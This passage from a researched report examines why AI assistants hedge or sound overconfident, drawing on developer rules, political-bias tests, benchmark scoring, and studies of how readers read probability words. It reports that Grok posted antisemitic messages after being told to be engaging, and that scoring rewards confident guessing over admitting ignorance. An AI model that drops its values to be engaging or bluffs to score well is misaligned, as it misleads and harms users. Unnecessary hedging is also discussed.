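The same episode at xAI provides some of the most direct evidence that a developer's rules can change what a model writes. Soon after the July update, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI removed parts of the instructions one at a time to find out which were responsible. According to the company's findings, quoted in Willison (2025), these included a line beginning "You tell it like it is", an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to make its replies more engaging.

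A few sentences about tone had therefore changed the substance of Grok's answers, and changing a system prompt requires no new ratings. The short neutrality instruction that made political answers more balanced and more popular with users worked the same way. Neither case shows that written rules explain an assistant's ordinary behaviour, and xAI was looking for offensive opinions rather than unjustified confidence.

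OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow its rules, the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short prompts to test 225 clauses of the Spec. Each prompt came with a note on what compliance would mean in that case. GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec, the note and the model's answer, then scored the answer from 1 to 7. It scored each answer five times, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

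| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These models mostly follow the Spec, by the grader's scores, so it is reasonable to look to the rules for part of the explanation. But the test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and the overall scores are weak evidence about false neutrality or expressions of uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur, so they warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. Some of the improvement over the older models may also come from changes to the Spec, since OpenAI trained those models before it wrote the current rules. The grader is itself an OpenAI model, so it may judge the validity of opposing views in the same way as the models it grades.

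### How developers test for political balance

OpenAI described a separate test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics and asked about each topic in five ways, from a charged liberal phrasing to a charged conservative one. A grading model then checked the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
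- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate perspectives exist
- declining to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated, from a sample of real use, that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. Most of those answers were not about politics, so the second figure is less reassuring than it looks.

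None of the five faults is unnecessary hedging. An assistant that described human-caused warming as "a view many scientists hold" and then presented the sceptics' case would not have dismissed the user, taken a side or refused to answer. A grader might object that the sceptical case isn't a legitimate perspective, but nothing in the list requires the grader to do so. A developer training a model to do well on this test would have a strong reason to remove one-sidedness but very little to remove false balance.

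Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair set the same task from opposite sides, for example by asking why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and then why the Republican approach is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both showed equal effort and quality, whether each acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the model had refused.

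| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing perspectives | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%.

The score for opposing perspectives could reward hedging. Anthropic's definition includes qualifications, caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so a model could raise its score by adding "however" to answers that didn't need it. The results suggest that the even-handedness score has less of this problem, because a model can do well on it without adding many caveats. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally even-handed, although Opus acknowledged opposing perspectives far more often. Llama 4 acknowledged them slightly more often than Sonnet but was much less even-handed.

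Even-handedness can still conflict with accuracy. Suppose one prompt in a pair asks for an essay arguing that childhood vaccines are safe, and the other asks for an essay arguing that they cause autism. An accurate assistant would write the first essay without reservations and decline the second or correct its premise, so its responses would look uneven. To make them look even, it would have to weaken the first essay or leave out the correction.

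Both companies answer this objection by limiting balance to open questions. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate perspectives exist, and Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. This is the right principle, and it would prevent false balance if models and graders always applied it correctly. But partisans often disagree about whether a perspective is legitimate, and both companies leave that decision to a language model. Their headline scores also combine all topics. To show whether models treat settled facts as open questions, the companies would need to report separate results for well-supported claims that one political side rejects.

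### The rule for US federal agencies

Governments can also write rules about uncertainty. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and truth-seeking. To meet the second requirement, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on turning these principles into contract terms and told agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026.

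Taken literally, the requirement amounts to something close to good calibration, because it ties hedging to the state of the evidence rather than to how controversial the subject is. It is also hard to meet, since the assistants that Peters and colleagues tested did worst when the evidence was contradictory.

However, the order's wording on uncertainty covers only suppliers that hedge too little on an open question. A supplier that hedges too much on a settled question breaks only the general duty to be truthful, and that breach is harder to prove. A cautious supplier might therefore qualify any answer that an official could dispute. The order applies to what agencies buy, not to what companies offer the public, though a company may prefer to train one model for both. The order can't explain the hedging that researchers observed before July 2025.

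### Tests that reward guessing

Rules about balance can't explain why assistants give confident wrong answers about chemistry or a stranger's date of birth. For these, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

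expected score for guessing = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

If a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, guessing gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, grades answers to everyday requests against a rubric and can give partial credit.

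They don't think scoring is the original source of the errors. A base model makes some mistakes even when its training text is entirely correct, because many facts follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but a model that does so scores lower than one that guesses.

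Their remedy is to tell the model how much a mistake will cost. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer.

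OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Thinking Mini, even though it made almost three times as many mistakes. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order, giving GPT-5 Thinking Mini 20.7 out of 100 and o4-mini 20.25.

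The argument that accuracy scores favour guessing is convincing. How much they affect training is less certain, because a benchmark affects a model indirectly, by influencing which methods developers keep and which models they release. The effect is more direct when developers use the same scoring to reward answers that a program can check. But developers can evidently resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5 Thinking Mini although it abstained on half the questions.

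The argument also explains less about tone than its supporters may assume. If the grader looks only at the city, "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" both earn a point. This scoring gives a model a reason to name a city but no reason to drop the weakener, unless the grader treats a hedged answer as no answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model gave lower scores to answers with weakeners, which remains a better explanation for the missing "maybe". Guessing and sounding sure may well have separate causes.

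Accuracy tests also explain little about how models answer political questions. Test designers need questions with an agreed answer, so they tend to avoid disputed claims. A model that learns to guess boldly on test questions might do the same on political questions, or it might learn to treat them differently.

### Differences between developers

Assistants from different companies behave differently, as we would expect if companies' rules and tests matter. In a 2026 test by the *Washington Post*, Gemini presented both sides far more often than ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues found weasel words more than twice as often in GPT-4o-mini's political answers as in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If all raters disliked one-sided answers, that alone would not produce such large gaps.

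The comparison can't identify the cause, though, because companies with different rules also hire different raters, train on different text and combine the stages of training in different ways. Each company's raters could have produced its assistant's habits independently of its written rules.

Comparing models from the same company holds more of these factors constant. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 within two months of each other in 2025. Opus acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of answers and Sonnet in 28%. Anthropic may have changed its guidance or training data between the releases, but the 18-point gap suggests that much of the variation could have causes other than a company's general policy on balance.

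### Rules enforced through preferences

A more basic objection is that developers often enforce their rules through preference tuning, so the rules and the raters may not be rival causes. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's excessive hedging came from their own instructions to raters. The model learned to hedge from the raters' choices, but the raters were applying OpenAI's policy. Someone who looked at only the preference data or only the instructions would miss part of the cause.

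Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't separate the two causes, because the judge often compares answers against written principles. Anthropic writes that its constitution "plays a crucial role in our training process". In its account of the political test, it also says it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match a list of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This is harmless on abortion or taxes. But on a well-supported claim that only one party accepts, a plain statement could make Claude sound like a supporter of that party, so the trait could reward a hedge that the constitution's rule against false balance forbids. Whether the trait or the rule has more influence depends on how the judge weighs them during training, which the published text doesn't make clear.

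People's preferences also shape the rules. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in September 2025 partly in response to public input. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then a standard ChatGPT model, to give fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and wrote that the update "directly reflects user feedback". The change required both users' complaints about the tone and the company's decision that they were right.

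Accuracy tests are easier to separate from raters, because a program can mark an answer without asking anyone which version they prefer. A developer could train copies of the same model only on checkable questions, penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions for some copies but not others. Any difference in how often the copies guess would come from the scoring.

To separate the effect of rules about politics from that of raters, a developer would need to vary the instructions and the raters independently. It could train four copies of one model, one for each combination of two politically different rater groups and two sets of instructions. One set would call for balance on every controversial subject, and the other only where the evidence is mixed. The rules would be the main cause if the copies' hedging on well-supported political claims varied with the instructions but not the rater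 group, and the raters would be if it varied with the group but not the instructions.

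## What readers understand by "likely", "very likely" and a plain statement

The four views of tuning mostly concern how a model's internal confidence becomes words. But even if an assistant's wording matched its internal confidence perfectly, readers who misread it could still end up far too sure or far too doubtful. OpenAI's preference for phrases such as "I think" over percentages therefore works only if readers infer roughly the intended degree of doubt.

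People who think assistants are too confident generally want them to say "probably" and "likely" more often, while people who think assistants are evasive about politics want them to say it less. Both groups make assumptions about readers, some of which psychologists have tested in detail, mainly with the language of climate reports.

### Fixed meanings for vague words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns probability ranges to a small set of phrases.

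| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a finding with a probability of 97% counts as "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". A reader who sees "likely" may reasonably assume that the writer could not justify "very likely". The choice of phrase can matter a lot in public debate. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) recounts that the IPCC called its conclusion that humans are causing warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013.

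Other organisations attach different numbers to the same words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* includes the scale of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists those of two intelligence bodies. To work out what ordinary readers mean by the words, Ho and colleagues also asked more than 300 Americans for the lowest, highest and best number for each phrase. They then found the points at which the best-fitting phrase changed, once using only the best numbers and once using all three.

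| Whose scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| US National Intelligence Council | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| UK Defence Intelligence | 55–70% | 75–85% |
| American readers, best numbers only | 45–65% | 65–100% |
| American readers, all three numbers | 40–75% | 75–100% |

On these scales, an American analyst would call a 78% chance "likely" and a British one would call it "very likely". Assistants learn their vocabulary from text by people who follow different conventions or none. Unless a developer defines "very likely" and tells users the definition, the phrase has no fixed meaning in an assistant's answer.

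### Readings drift towards 50%

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed each person 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. Participants used a slider to give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

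One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's scale at any time. Two more groups saw numbers next to the phrase in the sentence. One of these saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower part of it. The table gives the median best estimates for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
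|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

People's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, especially for the more extreme phrases. Adding "very" to "unlikely" did not change the median estimate. Estimates also varied widely between people. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that any of the IPCC report's authors meant that.

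Access to the scale made little difference. Only 6% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

Budescu's team repeated the test with a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2012 and published an international version in 2014. The international data comprise 10,792 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (Smithson 2015, *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*). Participants read eight IPCC sentences. In one condition, they had a scale to consult, as the IPCC's readers do, and in the other, every sentence included the numbers. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as much closer to 50% than the IPCC meant (Budescu 2016, *Improving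 communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they had the numbers.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. Mother Jones gives an average reading of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", without saying which of the team's studies produced these figures. They can't come from the 2009 experiment, because Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed its data and found an average of 81% for "very likely" among people who saw no numbers. The 62% might come from one of the later samples, which recruited people from well beyond a university. It is safer to treat 62% as a low estimate and 81% as a higher one.

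Some of the pull towards 50% probably comes from careless answers. If a sentence is meant to convey 95%, a reader can guess at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random mistakes lower the average. Before reanalysing the international data, Smithson removed about a fifth of the responses, mostly because people gave their lowest, best and highest estimates in an impossible order and may not have understood the task. Medians are less sensitive to such mistakes, which helps explain why the 2009 median for "very likely" was about 5 points above the average. But carelessness can hardly explain why the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit.

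### What numbers can and can't fix

EFSA recommends a scale adapted from the IPCC's, and EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* warns that verbal expressions used alone can cause significant misunderstanding. Since 2009, Budescu has proposed printing the number beside the word to prevent this. However, people prefer to communicate uncertainty in words, and an exact number can suggest more precision than the evidence allows. A range such as "very likely (above 90%)" mostly avoids this false precision.

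Much of the misunderstanding remains even when the phrase comes with numbers. In the 2009 experiment, people who read "very likely" with the IPCC's range beside it gave an average of 83%, although the range started at 90%. Some may not have noticed the range, and others may have doubted that the IPCC could be so sure.

Ho and colleagues tried the opposite remedy of changing the definitions to suit readers. They checked how often British and Australian readers' probability estimates for the IPCC sentences fell within each scale's ranges. The IPCC's own ranges contained only 25% to 27% of the estimates, even though the readers could consult those ranges. The ranges drawn from American usage contained 41% to 50%, so at least half the estimates still fell outside ranges based on how people use the words. No single definition can suit all readers, because they disagree about what the words mean.

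### The reader's beliefs and the subject

Readers' politics could also affect how they read the same phrase. In the 2009 experiment, people who were more worried about climate change tended to give higher numbers for "very likely", but Budescu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the other phrases. The later, larger studies did find one, according to the summary by Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*. People who believed more strongly in climate change read a prediction of it as more probable. In the 2012 survey, readings also varied with political ideology, but numbers beside the words helped people of all political views.

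An assistant could give two readers the same answer and leave them with different levels of confidence. Someone who accepts human-caused warming might take "very likely" as 90%, while a sceptic takes it as 60%. A researcher who compared only the assistant's answers would miss this difference. Readers have no political reason to interpret a vague phrase differently on a neutral subject, such as the melting point of a metal, so it would probably do less harm there.

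The probability readers attach to a phrase also depends on the subject. *Lost in Translation?* notes that readers take into account how common an event is and how bad it would be, and give higher probabilities when the same words describe something very negative. Juanchich and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that rain is "unlikely" and takes an umbrella in London but not in Madrid. Professionals also adjust for the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance may seem high for a danger that is normally rare and often fatal.

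Researchers who compare political and neutral answers therefore can't assume that equal wording conveys equal confidence. An assistant might use "likely" equally often about vaccine side effects and chemical reactions, but readers could infer different probabilities. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports somewhat reassuring evidence from several reviews that each person uses a given word fairly consistently. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. But other studies suggest that context can change how the same person reads a word.

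### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

If "very unlikely" were the mirror image of "very likely", a person who read "very likely" as 81% would read "very unlikely" as 19%. Smithson and colleagues tested this with the 2009 data. These were the averages for each group:

| What the group saw | "Very likely" | "Very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 80.9% | 34.8% |
| IPCC scale available | 81.6% | 31.4% |
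| IPCC range in the sentence | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Narrower range in the sentence | 85.6% | 22.5% |

The two columns should add up to 100% in each row, but the first row adds up to almost 116%. "Very unlikely" therefore left readers considerably less sure than "very likely" did. Readers' answers for "very unlikely" also varied more, even after the researchers allowed for answers tending to spread out more near the middle of a scale than near the end.

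The negative word may not explain the whole difference. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences had a second negative, because it described heat waves that will *not* become more frequent. Smithson and colleagues suspect that such sentences confused some readers and may account for a good part of the difference. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of the answers put the upper limit for "very unlikely" above 80%, which looks more like confusion about the sentence than a considered reading of the phrase.

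Juanchich and colleagues compared negative and positive ways of describing the same low probability. The IPCC's phrases for anything below 66% contain a negation, as in "unlikely" or "about as likely as not". The researchers wrote positive versions, such as "a small probability" and "an even chance". On average the two kinds of phrase conveyed similar probabilities, but each kind made people think about a different outcome.

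To measure this, the researchers asked 100 people how well predictions fitted with the reasons given for them. It sounds natural to say that Anna is unlikely to pass her test because she missed her classes, but odd to say that she is unlikely to pass because she studied hard. The second version sounds less odd with "a small likelihood". Participants rated the negative phrases as a better fit with reasons why the event would not happen, and the positive phrases with reasons why it would. A second group of 100 showed the same pattern for predictions about a landslide.

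The difference affected decisions in a role-playing experiment, where people who read the positive phrases were more likely to take a precaution that turned out to be necessary. A negative phrase such as "unlikely" makes people think about the event not happening, so they prepare less.

Measures of expressed confidence can miss this effect. For example, an assistant might write that one party's tax plan is "unlikely to raise unemployment" and that there is "a small chance" the other party's plan will raise it. A judge asked for the probability each phrase conveys would give about the same number for both, so the assistant would look even-handed. But the first phrase tends to make readers think of reasons why unemployment won't rise, and the second of reasons why it will. These experiments did not involve assistants, so they don't show whether any assistant does this.

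### When the answer comes from an assistant

Readers may treat a computer's phrases differently from a climate scientist's. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game in which people could get help from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. In the first version, 25 people saw 106 questions, mostly about capitals they were unlikely to know, such as that of Palau. They saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and had to decide from that wording whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

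Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it used a strengthener and when it made a plain statement. When it used a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. This suggests that an assistant can sound certain without claiming to be. The case for general overconfidence depends on this step, because reward models score plain statements higher than professions of certainty.

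The researchers also tried phrases that fell between certainty and doubt. "Very likely" belongs in this group. People varied widely in whether they relied on these phrases, so those that could best convey moderate confidence were also the ones on which readers agreed least. The climate studies found a similar spread.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. For one group, Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. For the other two, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and reliable after that.

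| Marvin's early fault | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure of five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure of five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Underconfidence did more damage at first, but players recovered fully once the wording became reliable. Players who had seen overconfident answers still chose worse over the next 30 rounds. They also began to misread the hedges. Marvin's hedged answers to this group were always wrong, yet players relied on them 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the control group.

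The scoring may have contributed to the difference. Players lost a point for trusting a wrong answer but only missed the chance to gain one when they looked up a right answer, so the overconfident answers may have been more memorable. The groups were small and entirely American, and the researchers excluded the fifth of players who scored worst. The result is still a warning about preference tuning, because a few confident errors early on could make an assistant's later, accurate wording less useful.

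Steyvers and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use, with real answers and full explanations. When they rewrote the explanations so that the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones and overestimated the model's accuracy less. Matching words to internal confidence therefore helps readers, even though they interpret the words loosely. A phrase is useful as long as readers trust claims that carry it more than claims with a weaker phrase, even if it doesn't convey exactly 95%.

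Whether a phrase counts as weaker depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer the same exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told them to include a phrase expressing confidence. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases used by OpenAI's GPT-4o weakened the claim. In Mandarin, 80% strengthened it, compared with 42% in English. These differences broadly follow how speakers of these languages write. Of the answers that GPT-4o gave with a strengthening phrase, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

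Rathi and colleagues had bilingual people play a version of the trivia game in both of their languages. The players were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, evidently because they took a Japanese "I think" partly as politeness. This largely cancelled out the protection that the extra hedging in Japanese would otherwise have given against relying on wrong answers.

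The finding suggests that more hedging can correct overconfidence only up to a point. If developers trained an assistant to put "I think" in front of nearly everything, English readers might learn to ignore it too. They could also learn to ignore "this is a complex issue" if an assistant opened every political answer with it, because the phrase would carry no information about the claim that follows.

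### From 95% in the model to 62% in the reader

Suppose a model's internal confidence in a disputed claim is 95%, and the evidence also supports the claim at 95%. "Very likely" describes this accurately on the IPCC's scale. The assistant could also state the claim plainly, which is assumed here to convey 100% confidence.

| Wording | Reader's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely", using the Mother Jones average | 62% | 33 points too low |
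| "Very likely", using the 2009 average without numbers | 81% | 14 points too low |
| "Very likely (above 90%)", using the 2009 average | 83% | 12 points too low |
| Plain statement, if the reader takes it as certain | 100% | 5 points too high |

"Very likely" matches the assistant's internal confidence but leaves the reader too doubtful. A plain statement slightly overstates that confidence and leaves the reader slightly too sure. In this case, the plain statement leaves the reader closer to the evidence, even though it represents the assistant's confidence less accurately.

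That result depends on the high starting figure. If readers take "very likely" to mean 81% and a plain statement to mean 100%, the plain statement leaves them closer to the truth only when the right figure is above the midpoint, 90.5%. If they take "very likely" to mean 62%, the midpoint falls to 81%. If the right figure is 70%, a plain statement would leave readers 30 points too high, while "very likely" would leave them 11 points too high on the first reading or 8 points too low on the second. Plain statements therefore suit well-supported claims and do the most harm on claims that are only fairly probable.

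The problem is worse for false claims. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, and calls it "very unlikely". If readers understood the phrase as they did in the 2009 climate sentences, they would take the probability to be 35%, or 41% using the Mother Jones figure. A flat statement that vaccines don't cause autism would leave them much closer to the truth. On myths like this one, a hedge that is accurate on the IPCC's scale could have much the same effect as false balance.

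The chain also shows a weakness in faithfulness scores, which depend on how the judge, usually a language model, interprets the words. If internal confidence is 95% and the judge assigns "very likely" a probability of 95%, there is no gap and the sentence scores a perfect 1. If the judge assigns it 62%, the same sentence scores 0.67. A high faithfulness score is therefore good for users only if the judge interprets the words as they do.

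These calculations combine results from experiments that measured different things. In the climate studies, readers estimated what probability the *authors* meant, so a sceptical reader could answer 95% while personally believing 20%. Zhou and colleagues recorded whether people relied on an answer. Their figure of nearly 90% for plain statements is the share of choices in which people relied on the answer, so it doesn't show that readers thought the answers were 90% likely to be right, or establish the 100% used in the example.

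The scoring in the longer games makes the difference clear. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, then

expected score for relying = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is above zero whenever p is more than 50%. A player who thought Marvin was 62% likely to be right should rely on it every time, just like one who thought it was 99% likely. In such a game, a reader who took "very likely" as 62% would lose nothing by the misunderstanding.

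The loss appears when mistakes carry a larger penalty. If a reader lost four points instead of one for relying on a wrong answer, the expected score would be 5p − 4, and relying on the answer would be worthwhile only above 80%. A reader who correctly understood the claim as 95% likely would expect to gain 0.75 points and should rely on it. One who took "very likely" as 62% would expect to lose 0.9 points and should look elsewhere, while one who took it as 81% would expect to gain only 0.05. The harm a faithful hedge does therefore depends on what the reader has to decide, as well as on the probability the reader has in mind.

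## Whether hedging costs a speaker credibility

A reader can understand "probably" exactly as the speaker meant it and still think less of the speaker for using it. If raters react this way, preference tuning will discourage hedging even when the hedge is accurate. The preference data can't show whether they do, because raters may have rejected hedged texts for other faults. Psychologists have tested this more directly with human advisers, witnesses and scientists, by changing how sure the speaker sounded without changing the quality of the information.

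### The confidence heuristic

For *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone ran three experiments in which college students judged two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. An early account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks they judged, yet two thirds of students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

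Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct forecasts students thought the adviser had made.

Judging accuracy by confidence often works, because people who know more tend to be surer. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have better evidence. For a rater who can't check an answer, confidence may be the best evidence available, but it loses its value once training makes an assistant sound sure of everything.

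### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken a dislike of hesitant people for a dislike of uncertain information. In the 11 studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another.

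Most participants who had to choose between advisers preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. But people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". That is awkward for assistants, which are much more likely to write "probably" than to give a range.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In all but one of the studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser gave a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

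These results are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, since the less popular adviser in that study also gave numerical probabilities. Differences between people may partly explain the conflict. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Preference tuning could therefore encourage or discourage the same hedge, depending on who rates it.

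*Simplifying Science* (Jensen, 2007) observed that journalists routinely strip caveats from research findings, and asked whether this affects how credible scientists and journalists seem. In Jensen's 2008 experiment, 601 students read news about cancer research that either included or omitted the research's limitations. Including them increased trust and made no significant difference to perceived expertise, according to *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020). *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a follow-up by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues with 1,082 people and four news stories, found that hedged stories made readers less fatalistic but no more sceptical.

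Jensen's results are among the more favourable findings. Gustafson and Rice list six publications in which admitting a gap in knowledge had a positive effect and seven in which it had a negative one.

### Trust in the number and trust in its source

A hedge can reduce belief in a claim without reducing trust in the person who makes it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) measured belief and trust separately. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

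The table combines this experiment with three others. It gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Negative figures mean less trust than when readers saw no uncertainty.

| Added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement that it is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

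Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, and the verbal statement reduced it slightly (d = 0.21). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw no uncertainty would trust the source more than a random reader of the verbal statement about 56% of the time.

The larger fall in trust in the number may be reasonable, since people who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain should trust it less once they learn that it is. The comparison also doesn't show that words are worse than numbers in general, because only the range gave the size of the uncertainty. A phrase such as "probably between 1.4 and 1.6 million" would have been a fairer match for it.

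Readers responded more to the mention of uncertainty than to its size. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". This had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed and only a small effect on trust. In other experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. An assistant that uses such words throughout its answers may therefore avoid losing credibility, but without making users aware of the uncertainty.

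The fourth experiment used a politically contested figure, net migration from the European Union to the United Kingdom. The verbal statement again reduced trust in the figure (d = 0.42), but the range had no significant effect. Neither affected trust in the civil servants responsible. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less overall, but reacted to the uncertainty much as others did.

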